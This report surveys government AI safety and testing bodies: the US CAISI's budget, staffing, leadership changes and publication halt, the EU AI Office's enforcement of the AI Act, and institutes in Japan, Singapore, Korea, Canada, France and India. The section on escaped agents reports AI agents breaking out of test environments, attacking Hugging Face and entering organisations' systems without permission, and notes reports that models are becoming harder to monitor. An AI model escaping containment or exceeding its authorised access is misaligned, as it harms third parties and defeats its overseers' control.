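The small American institute added to its capacity for the o1 tests with help from other federal agencies. Specialists from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helped with the cyber tests, and the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

The institute had formalized such cooperation a month earlier, on 20 November 2024, when it launched the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which it chaired. The first members also included the Defense Department and the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. They planned to develop evaluations together and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming in areas such as nuclear,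 chemical and biological security. The taskforce gave the institute access to expertise, such as in nuclear weapons, that it could not have hired within a year, but part of its testing capacity therefore belonged to agencies with other priorities.

TRAINS survived the change of administration. In May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies.

### Ten million dollars a year

Congress gave the institute up to $10 million for fiscal 2024, more than five months after that fiscal year began in October 2023. Best of AI's *As NIST funding challenges persist, Schumer announces $10 million* (2024) relayed a VentureBeat report in which Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer called the money a "strong down payment". The regular amount has stayed the same since.

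| Fiscal year | Regular funding from Congress | Technology Modernization Fund |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | up to $10 million | – |
| 2025 | $10 million | part of a $10 million loan |
| 2026 | up to $10 million | the rest of the loan |
| 2027 | $27 million requested | – |

The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, a government fund for improving federal technology. The General Services Administration's July 2024 announcement, *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024), listed the loan's purposes as building evaluation tools, testing models and safeguards, issuing guidance and conducting research. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million by spreading the loan across fiscal 2025 and 2026.

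The 2026 spending bill included $55 million for all of NIST's AI research and measurement work, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), an appeal to the congressional committees that allocate money. The centre's share was $10 million, and Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) gave the same amount. *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* (Cummings, 2026) wrongly described the full $55 million as the centre's own allocation. The 2025 figure in the table also comes from Cummings, so it is the weakest of the three, although it fits the figures for the years on either side.

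The loan also explains why comparisons with Britain vary. The Associated Press put UK AISI's budget at about eight times the American one, using the regular $10 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put British funding at almost six times the American level, using the $15 million that includes the loan. Both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

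For fiscal 2027, the Trump administration asked Congress for $27 million for the centre: an $11 million base and $16 million for faster testing of frontier models, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. Other proposals were higher, including the Institute for Progress' estimate that everything the administration wanted the centre to do would cost $84 million. The fiscal year began on 1 October 2026, but in November Associated Press still reported the centre's allocation as $10 million a year.

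### How many people work there

The unit's growth is harder to track than that of UK AISI, whose chair regularly published counts of its technical researchers. The most reliable figure for 2024 covers only the leadership team, which had seven members in April. For 2026, Transformer reported that UK AISI had more than three times as many staff as the US unit.

The staff count this ratio implies for the centre depends on which figure Transformer used for UK AISI. If Transformer compared everyone at both bodies and UK AISI had about 250 people, the centre had fewer than 84. If it used the often-quoted British figure of about 100, which probably leaves out support staff, the centre had fewer than 34.

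The centre's budget makes the smaller number more likely. The Institute for Progress estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in total, so $15 million would pay for 42 people if the centre bought nothing else. After the think tank's allowances for overheads, contracts and computing power, it would pay for about 33. The centre could have more people if it pays less, or if universities and other agencies pay some of its staff. It is therefore uncertain whether the centre has ever had 30 technical staff, the number UK AISI had reached by May 2024.

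The centre's hiring had stopped by autumn 2026. In December 2025 NIST had invited engineers, biologists, cyber specialists and measurement scientists to express interest, in *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. On 30 September 2026 NIST's *Careers at CAISI* listed six teams, covering agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment and partnerships. None of them was hiring, although the applied systems team still took part in a research fellowship programme. 30 September was the last day of both the fiscal year and the period covered by the loan, so money may have been the reason. The centre also had no permanent director, which could have held up hiring.

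### A new administration and a new mandate

The institute had no founding law to protect it when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. He revoked Biden's executive order on his first day, and Kelly left in February. The same month, news that NIST might dismiss hundreds of recently hired employees raised fears for the institute, which had done most of its recruiting within the previous year.

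The institute survived, but on 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations", according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Britain had dropped the word "safety" from its institute's name less than four months earlier.

Under Lutnick's mandate, the centre kept its main work of negotiating voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of national security risks, especially in cyber security, biology and chemical weapons. The limit to unclassified work became important a year later, when the White House gave classified testing to other agencies. The mandate dropped work on discrimination and the authentication of AI-generated content, and added assessments of foreign AI systems, including searches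 for backdoors (hidden ways to control a system) and covert foreign influence. Lutnick also wanted the centre to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan gave the centre 17 tasks. This made the centre look more important than its budget did. The Institute for Progress points out that the plan's recommendations do not bind the agencies they concern.

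Christiano was still head of AI safety in mid-2026, and two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it was testing and researching frontier models, as it had since its creation. Transformer also reported that many people consider the centre's technical talent among the strongest in Washington.

### Chinese models and the agreements of May 2026

Two of the centre's best-known publications under its new name dealt with the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The first, published on 30 September 2025, reported "shortcomings and risks" in the company's models. The second, on DeepSeek V4 Pro, followed on 1 May 2026. In a letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) praised the centre for revealing security weaknesses, information that could help American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

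Such reports were easier to publish than reports on unreleased American models. DeepSeek releases its models' weights for anyone to download, so the centre needed no agreement with the company and did not risk losing future access. But the government had told the centre to help secure American dominance in AI standards, which gave it a reason to want results unflattering to DeepSeek. Outsiders can check these findings more easily than most, because they can download the models and repeat the tests.

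On 5 May 2026 the centre announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which cover assessments before and after a model's release. The centre had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. It now had agreements with five major developers, including the two first signed under the previous administration.

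The centre's total of more than 40 evaluations is hard to compare with UK AISI's "more than 30" models, because a testing body can evaluate one model several times. The centre also didn't publish a list of its evaluations, so readers can tell from the total that testing had become routine, but not how thorough it was. Later that month, the Commerce Department removed a section about the three new agreements from its website without explanation, Transformer reported.

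### Two directors in four months

Before the May agreements, the White House had removed the centre's director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. The administration had chosen Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in April. Transformer attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, with which it was in dispute.

Burns had the kind of experience that UK AISI had worked hard to recruit. His removal showed that a job at a leading company could disqualify a candidate if that company was in a dispute with the White House. Few people know how to test frontier models without having worked for or closely with a developer, so such a rule would considerably reduce the number of qualified candidates.

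His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned in the summer after three months, and the administration did not explain why, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV. Arvind Raman, who heads NIST, took over on an interim basis and was still doing both jobs in November.

### The order to stop publishing

The administration told the centre in June to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that the White House was reining in the centre as concerns about national security grew. Republican senator Ted Budd cited the article when he wrote to two White House officials on 26 June, asking that the centre be free to publish "to the extent possible".

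A week before the article appeared, Trump signed an executive order that gave sensitive testing to other agencies. It directed the Treasury secretary and the heads of the NSA and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models. They would also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The head of the NSA would decide when developers and researchers could see the assessments. The order reduced the centre's role in one of its main areas of work.

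There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, and UK AISI also withholds results. But a general stop to publication withholds more than dangerous details, and it prevents outside experts from checking the centre's methods or noticing what an evaluation misses.

The dates of the two DeepSeek reports are consistent with the order, because the later one came out more than five weeks before the newspaper article. It is less clear whether the assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, is also consistent, because NDTV mentioned that it had been published when reporting Fall's resignation but did not say when. If the centre published that assessment after early June, the stop either began later than reported or made an exception for Chinese models. In August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press reported that the centre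 had stopped publishing its research.

### The restrictions on Anthropic's models

Also in June, the government blocked access to two of Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos and Fable 5, on national security grounds. The Commerce Department, the centre's parent, formally imposed the restrictions through export controls. This should have been an important moment for the centre, which Commerce had created to assess such risks.

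The centre seems to have tested the model a few days before Anthropic took it offline. Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities and later held technical meetings with the company and other officials. But according to Transformer, the evaluations had little influence on the outcome. The decision resulted from a struggle between people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Lutnick lifted the restrictions after nearly three weeks and said Anthropic had dealt with the government's concerns.

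This account relies partly on unnamed sources, and technical advice can shape a decision without leaving much trace. Other evidence supports the account, though. Transformer noted that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the American centre. The centre may have reported weaknesses privately to companies that chose not to credit it. Yet it was also not part of Gold Eagle, a White House programme launched that summer to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities, even though Commerce took part.

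The Anthropic case came closer to a government decision about a tested model than anything in the joint reports of 2024. The centre had run a test and the government had restricted a model, but nobody has shown that the test led to the restriction.

### Towards the White House

Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in September 2026, and the centre followed, using the name CAISSI by 30 September. On 4 October, he announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reported that the force would coordinate the federal government's work on AI and answer directly to Trump and Wiles.

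On 12 October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. CNA, which relayed the report, did not name the three officials. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with Commerce and argued that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI.

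A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier. That would have been around April, when the White House removed Burns. The invitation would explain why Senator Budd addressed his June letter to the two men and sent Lutnick only a copy.

On 8 November, the Associated Press reported that, according to two former officials, CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). The centre formally remained part of the Commerce Department. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement.

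Critics fear that political appointees could change or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research organisation, also argued that treating model safety as a national security matter brings secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The order to stop publishing strengthens these concerns, because outsiders can no longer check the centre's assessments for sudden changes in tone or method that might show someone had altered a result.

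Supporters of the move expect it to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of June support their case, because the centre played only a marginal part even though it then had more formal distance from the White House. Members of both parties in Congress have shown interest in increasing the centre's funding. According to FedScoop, Republican representative Jay Obernolte proposed raising it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because he thought nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. If the White House asks developers to hold back models until US officials have tested them, as reports in the autumn suggested it might, it will need people who can run those tests quickly.

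Both readings could be true, since the centre could gain influence over decisions while losing the freedom to reach unwelcome conclusions. By early November, however, the losses were easier to see than the gains. The centre had the same regular budget as in 2024, it had no permanent director, and its officials answered informally to people outside their department.

Some of its work is still public. The DualChem benchmark and NIST's draft guidance on uplift evaluations, both published in the autumn, help others test models. Neither is a CAISSI report on a particular model, the kind of publication the administration stopped in June.

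## European Union: staffing the AI Office to enforce the AI Act

Unlike the British and American institutes, the EU AI Office enforces a law. It belongs to DG CONNECT, the European Commission's digital department. According to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), all companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU must document the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Companies whose models may pose "systemic risks" must also address dangers such as biological weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control.

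These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information and access, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Lawfare put the maximum for Google's parent company, Alphabet, at more than €9 billion. Under Article 101 of the Act, the 3% limit also applies to withholding information or access. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the same limit for these offences, but Lawfare gave a lower one of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million.

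The AI Office has several possible starting dates. The Commission established it in January 2024 and it began work on 21 February, according to BABL AI's *New European AI Office to Implement AI Act*. In May the Commission announced a fuller structure, with separate units for AI safety and for regulation and compliance, to start on 16 June. The office sent its first formal information requests in August 2026, 31 months after its creation and 26 months after the June reorganisation. It had gained the power to send them only three weeks earlier, but it had two years to prepare because lawmakers had fixed that date in advance.

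### From 85 people to more than 140

The Commission expected the AI Office to have more than 140 staff when it started work in June 2024, according to the Law Society Gazette's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). Reaching that number took about two years. In December 2024, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act, counted about 85 staff, only about 30 of whom were implementing the Act (*Getting serious about AI rules*, 2024).

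By autumn 2025 the office had more than 125 people and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought the total to about 160, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. In mid-2026, however, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, gave the total as "more than 140" in a parliamentary reply, reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Either the office recruited fewer people than planned or some of the recruits replaced people who left. At least two employees moved to UK AISI in 2025.

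| Date | Whole office | People overseeing models or implementing the Act |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 (planned) | over 140 | – |
| December 2024 | about 85 | about 30 implementing the AI Act |
| Autumn 2025 | over 125 | – |
| Mid-2026 | over 140 | over 40 in the AI Safety unit |
| 30 July 2026 | – | 71 in the safety and compliance units together |
| During 2027 (planned) | – | about 40 more in the two units |

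The last column is more useful for comparing the office with testing institutes. According to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, the two units that oversee models had 71 people just before enforcement began. That was roughly half the office. The other four units work on robotics and AI research, innovation policy, health, and AI for social purposes. They promote AI in Europe, and their staff don't add to the Commission's ability to test a frontier model.

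Even the 71 do much more than test. The AI Safety unit deals with the most advanced models. The compliance unit also covers practices the Act bans, such as manipulative AI systems. Under a 2026 amendment to the Act, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, the office now also supervises AI systems, such as chatbots, that run on their provider's own model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms and search engines.

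Reports differ on the size of the safety unit. Virkkunen said it had more than 40 people, but Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit responsible for evaluations at 36. The counts are only weeks or months apart, so a few departures or different rules about whom to count could explain the gap.

At the end of July the Associated Press reported that the office was expanding by 38 people, who would begin monitoring AI companies (McNeil, 2026, in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). The number is close to the 40 or so posts planned for 2027, for which applications were open until 8 September, so these may be the same posts. If so, the new team did not yet exist when enforcement started, although the report makes it sound as if it was ready.

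The AI Office may have reached 30 technical staff, but the date is uncertain. Transformer reported that the Commission recruited 27 "technology specialists" in two hiring rounds in 2024. Virkkunen said that most of the safety unit's members have technical backgrounds, which implies at least 21 people in a unit of just over 40. More technical staff probably work in the compliance unit. But technology specialists may read companies' risk assessments or draft guidelines instead of running evaluations.

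The Commission formed the office largely by reorganising DG CONNECT's existing AI directorate, so some of the staff already worked for the Commission. The headcounts do not separate these officials from new recruits, but their number can be roughly estimated. Voss recalled a promise of 80 additional staff from December 2023. Subtracting them from the planned 140 leaves about 60 existing staff. Adding the 27 technology specialists gives 87, close to Voss's count of 85 at the end of 2024, though the match may be partly luck because some of the specialists could have arrived later. These figures suggest that transferred officials made up about two thirds of the office in its first months, and that it had recruited only a few dozen people from outside.

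### Vacancies at the top

The safety unit attracted some well-qualified people early on. Its first member was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the think tank RAND. Simon Möller came from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from UK AISI. But in autumn 2025, more than a year after the June reorganisation, the unit still had no head. Transformer blamed the office's hiring problems on lower pay than AI companies offer, slow procedures and the requirement that staff be EU citizens.

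The office also prepared its evaluation methods for two years without a lead scientific adviser, who was supposed to give them scientific direction and support the testing of models. Applications for the job closed in December 2024. The Commission announced that it had appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, at the end of July 2026, about 19 months later and days before enforcement began.

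It is unclear when the safety unit got a permanent head. The Commission named Abate in its announcement on the start of enforcement but did not mention the other post.

The AI Office's funding was also tight. Transformer cited figures from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, showing that the office had €46.5 million, less than half the £100 million the British taskforce started with. The comparison is rough because the British sum was a launch fund rather than an annual budget, and the AI Office has many tasks besides testing.

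### Contracts, the scientific panel and other EU bodies

The Commission has tried to fill some of the gaps with outside help. According to its online guide to the Act, it invited companies and research groups to bid for contracts to provide technical assistance on AI safety. One part of the tender covers the safety and security of AI agents. Contractors can build tests in fields where the office has no specialists, and the Commission's hiring rules don't apply to them. But the office still needs people who can specify the work, recognize a weak test and defend the results if a developer challenges them in court.

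The largest group of outside experts is the Scientific Panel, which has 60 independent members. The Commission appointed them on 1 June 2026, two months before enforcement began, according to Foxxe Labs' *EU AI Act Enforcement Machinery Goes Live with Scientific Panel Appointment*. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair.

Besides giving advice, the panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if its members believe that a model poses a systemic risk. Such an alert is one of the grounds for evaluating the model. The Commission can also appoint panel members to carry out an evaluation. This could give the office access to almost as many experts as the two oversight units have staff, but panel members are independent advisers who also assist national authorities, so the office cannot count on them for daily work.

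Other EU bodies contribute. The cybersecurity agency ENISA supports DG CONNECT, and Anthropic offered the agency access to its Mythos model in 2026. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, part of the Commission's Joint Research Centre, has a seat on the AI Board, where national governments coordinate their work on the Act. The Commission originally set up the centre to help enforce its rules for online platforms. The experts at these bodies, like those on the American TRAINS taskforce, have other duties.

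### The Code of Practice

The office's first major product was the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which describes how developers can meet their duties under the Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Independent experts drafted it, and the office organised the process with what Voss called "only a small team". The Code was due in early May 2025, nine months after the Act came into force. The Commission published it in July, about two months late but shortly before the duties took effect.

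By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) also lists Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show in another way that it complies with the AI Act. According to Lawfare, the Commission has told such companies to expect more requests for information.

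During the following year the office could question companies but could not punish them for ignoring its questions. It held "technical compliance dialogues", in which developers explained how they assess and reduce risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these talks "a first tool of choice" and says they will continue now that the office has stronger powers. The talks resemble UK AISI's cooperation with the companies, but developers now know that the Commission can compel them if the talks fail.

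A cooperative approach suits an office with few specialists, because a company's own engineers can explain a model faster than outsiders can work it out. But it makes the office depend on what the companies choose to tell it.

### The first information requests

The office first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, when it sent requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, who represents model developers in the EU. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August, which supports this date. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but it may have confused the requests with their announcement, since Virkkunen wrote about them on LinkedIn that weekend.

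The Commission asked developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to those evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. It sent a second set of questions, about copyright, to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not replied to informal questions.

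The Commission did not name the companies that received the requests. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* described the requests as a step that can precede a formal investigation. They were titled "Simple request for information". Euractiv explained that if a company does not answer, the Commission can send another request and then impose a fine if the company ignores that one too.

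Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that all the companies had answered the questions about safety by early November, Diário de Notícias reported in *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. The office was still analysing the replies more than two months after sending the requests.

### Escaped agents and the limits of the Act

The AI Office's first serious challenge came from accidents during AI companies' own testing. In July 2026, AI agents running on two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations without permission. Developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, and both companies did.

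In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating the two companies and raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Lawyers disagreed, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). One likely reason is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A company could argue that this exemption covers an accident with an unreleased model. But the Act also requires developers to manage the risks of their most advanced models, and that duty would mean little if it did not cover the period in which accidents are most likely.

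"Investigating" probably overstated what the Commission was doing. On 6 November, almost four months after the Hugging Face attack, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, which models were involved, what had happened in Europe and how the companies had changed their practices. Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said that information requests are always the first step and that investigations could follow.

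The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, as Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Testers could examine this themselves if they had the models. When the Commission presented the office's structure in 2024, Commissioner Margrethe Vestager promised that the office would "evaluate and test general-purpose AI". By early December 2026, the Commission had announced no evaluation of a model under its new powers, no formal investigation of a developer under the Act's rules for general-purpose models, and no fine, and the office had not published an evaluation of a named frontier model.

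Four months is a short time for a regulator that expects companies to challenge its decisions. The first duties under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms, took effect in August 2023. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months, but it imposed no fines in the first year. Lawfare pointed out that the team enforcing that law was larger and had experience from competition cases.

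Politics may also make the Commission cautious, because most leading AI developers are American. When it announced an €890 million fine against Google under another digital law in summer 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years".

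### How many people would be enough?

Critics have proposed two main staffing targets for the office. Voss wanted more than 200 people in the safety and compliance units by the end of 2025. Seven months later, they had about a third of that number. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. If the Commission fills all 40 planned posts and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people at the end of 2027. They would then need to add about 16 people a year to reach 160 by the end of 2030.

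This calculation overstates the Commission's supervisory staff, because it counts everyone in the two units as a supervisor of general-purpose models. Not all the planned posts are technical. In *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), the European Commission invited applications from lawyers, paralegals and operations specialists as well as technologists, but didn't say how many of each it would hire.

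Voss justified his target by pointing to two other teams. Virkkunen had promised 200 people for enforcing the Digital Services Act, and UK AISI already had more than 150 employees without a law to implement. These examples show that governments could build larger teams, but not how many people it takes to supervise perhaps a dozen leading AI developers. Online platforms and AI models create different amounts of work, and UK AISI conducts research that a regulator could leave to others.

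How many staff the AI Office needs depends on who tests the models. Virkkunen said that developers of very capable models must use outside experts to test them, so the office could concentrate on checking whether those tests were adequate. A relatively small team might be able to do this. In an open letter in November 2026, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain objected that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify these claims, such as those about computing power and evaluation results. They also wanted it to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fine companies or remove models from the market.

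The critics have the stronger case on incidents. A well-prepared office can check paperwork with a few dozen people, but the Commission learned of some escaped agents from newspapers and had to ask the developers what had happened. More staff would not have solved this completely, since the companies themselves did not fully know what had happened. But staff who could rerun a test or examine the agents' records would at least have given the Commission evidence to compare with the companies' answers.

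The Commission has defended its preparations. When the Polish MEP Piotr Müller asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models, Virkkunen pointed to the safety unit's 40-odd members, the support from ENISA and the compulsory access that would begin in August. The Commission's guide to the Act also states that the office has established the "structures and competencies" it needs to use its powers.

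During the negotiations on the Digital Omnibus, Parliament asked for the office to have adequate money and technical resources and enough staff with a deep understanding of AI, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. But it left the amounts to the normal budget process. The 40 posts for 2027 also depend on that process and on the EU's long-term budget for 2028 to 2034. The Commission has reserved the right to postpone or stop the recruitment, even though the AI Act makes the office's duties permanent.

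## Institutes in Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and India

Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and India announced AI institutes between December 2023 and January 2025. Japan's opened about two months after it was announced and South Korea's after six, while Singapore's existed from the day of the announcement. All six governments saved time by building on existing agencies, laboratories or research centres. But this did not give them teams of testers, and South Korea's institute opened with eight people.

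In the table, "not confirmed" means that there is no firm public figure or date.

| Country | Announced | Opened | Form and host | Budget | Staff | First guide or evaluation | Tests before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | December 2023 | 14 February 2024 | Unit in the IPA, a government IT agency | ¥380 million, then ¥8.8 billion, in supplementary budgets | 31 in April 2026 | Two guides, September 2024 | None confirmed |
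| Singapore | 22 May 2024 | 22 May 2024 | University research centre with a new title | S$50 million for the centre, from October 2022 | Not confirmed | Joint test, November 2024 | None confirmed |
| South Korea | 21 May 2024 | 27 November 2024 | Unit in ETRI, a public laboratory | Not confirmed | 8 at opening, about 30 planned | Joint test, February 2025 | None confirmed |
| Canada | April 2024 | November 2024 | Government office with research partners | C$50 million over five years | Not confirmed | Joint test, February 2025 | None confirmed |
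| France | 31 January 2025 | 31 January 2025 | Network of existing bodies | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Joint test, February 2025 | None confirmed |
| India | January 2025 | Not confirmed | Network of universities and other partners | Possibly ₹200 million at first | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | None confirmed |

### A host, a new title or a network

South Korea put its institute inside an existing laboratory, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI). ETRI could provide researchers, administrators and a legal employer, so the government did not have to found a new organisation. At the opening of the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, President Yoon Suk-yeol promised to launch the institute within the year, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korea to Launch AI Safety Research Institute Within the Year*. His science minister, Lee Jong-ho, named ETRI as the host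 the next day, according to Daum News' *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI*.

South Korean officials visited the British, American and Japanese institutes before settling on a plan. By October they had decided that the institute would have policy, evaluation and technology divisions and offices in Pangyo, a technology district near Seoul (Asia Business Daily, *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*). On 12 November the government appointed as director Kim Myuhng-joo, a professor at Seoul Women's University who specialises in trustworthy AI (MLex, *South Korea appoints AI ethics expert to head AI Safety Institute*, 2024). The institute opened on 27 November, a month before the president's deadline (The Korea Times, *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches*, 2024).

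Only eight people from ETRI were in post around the institute's launch, although the October plan had promised ten, plus some staff on loan from elsewhere. The institute wanted 18 people by January 2025 and about 30 eventually. ETRI had made it easy to open the institute, but Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* linked the staff shortage to the institute's position as an ETRI affiliate, and noted that the shortage limited both international cooperation and support for safety work.

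Singapore was even faster because it gave an existing research centre a second title. The Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University became the country's AI Safety Institute on 22 May 2024, according to NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). EDB's *NTU to set up 50m centre to advance digital trust technologies* reports that the government had unveiled the centre two years earlier, with S$50 million for research on subjects such as privacy protection, secure data sharing and digital identity. The centre says its grant began on 1 October 2022, almost 20 months before the designation.

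The interval of zero days from announcement to launch is therefore correct, but it is a poor measure of how long Singapore needed to build the organisation. The US had used a similar method in 2018, when it turned part of the Department of Homeland Security into CISA. Renaming an existing body gives a government a working organisation with offices, money and researchers from the first day, but privacy specialists still have to learn how to test AI agents. There is no public count of how many of the centre's researchers moved to AI testing. Singapore had an advantage in its partner, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a regulator that already worked on AI testing. Singapore AISI describes its evaluation work as a joint effort with IMDA.

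France formed its institute, INESIA, without creating a new legal entity. INESIA links the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE and PEReN, a government team that analyses digital platforms. The prime minister's national security office and the economics ministry coordinate them. Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute* gives 31 January 2025 as the founding date, but France was already taking part in international work. Inria had agreed in February 2024 to cooperate with UK AISI, and France joined the first meeting of the international network of institutes that November.

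India also chose a network. In January 2025 its IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced a "hub and spoke" model, in which a small centre coordinates work at universities and other partner institutions. The ministry had consulted technology companies, industry associations and universities the previous October and decided to focus on standards and identifying risks, not on regulation. The same Wikipedia article mentions a possible initial budget of 200 million rupees (20 crore), from money the government had already set aside for safe and trusted AI. It is unclear how much of that the institute received.

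A network gives a government access to many specialists as soon as it is announced. But the specialists still work for institutions with their own priorities. If a developer offered a model for two weeks of testing, someone would have to persuade several institutions to drop other work at once. A country with few central staff may find this hard even if it has enough experts overall.

The Canadian government promised C$50 million for an institute in April 2024 and opened it in November as part of its innovation department. The institute relies on other organisations for much of its scientific capacity. The National Research Council carries out some of the research, and CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, runs a programme that funds academics. UK AISI announced a partnership with the Canadian institute in May 2024, about six months before it opened.

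### Japan from announcement to first guides

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced Japan's institute in December 2023, the month after the Bletchley summit, according to Japan AISI's *AI Safety Institute (AISI)* (2024). It opened on 14 February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), according to the economy ministry's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (METI, 2024). Its director, Akiko Murakami, came from the insurance company Sompo and is still a senior executive there.

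The IPA houses the secretariat. Ten ministries and agencies took part in the institute at the start, and the health, agriculture and transport ministries joined later. The Cabinet Office leads the council that reviews government policy for the institute, and a steering committee chaired by Murakami assesses its projects. Five research and technology organisations, including the IPA and the research institute RIKEN, signed a partnership agreement in August 2024. They provide expertise the secretariat lacks.

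Japan AISI's first product came out in April 2024, less than three months after the institute's launch. It was a "crosswalk", a document that matches the terms and concepts in Japan's AI guidelines for businesses with those in NIST's risk management framework. A company that follows one can use the crosswalk to see what the other calls for. According to Japan AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025), the work had started in January, before the institute opened. The short interval between launch and first product therefore partly reflects officials' earlier work.

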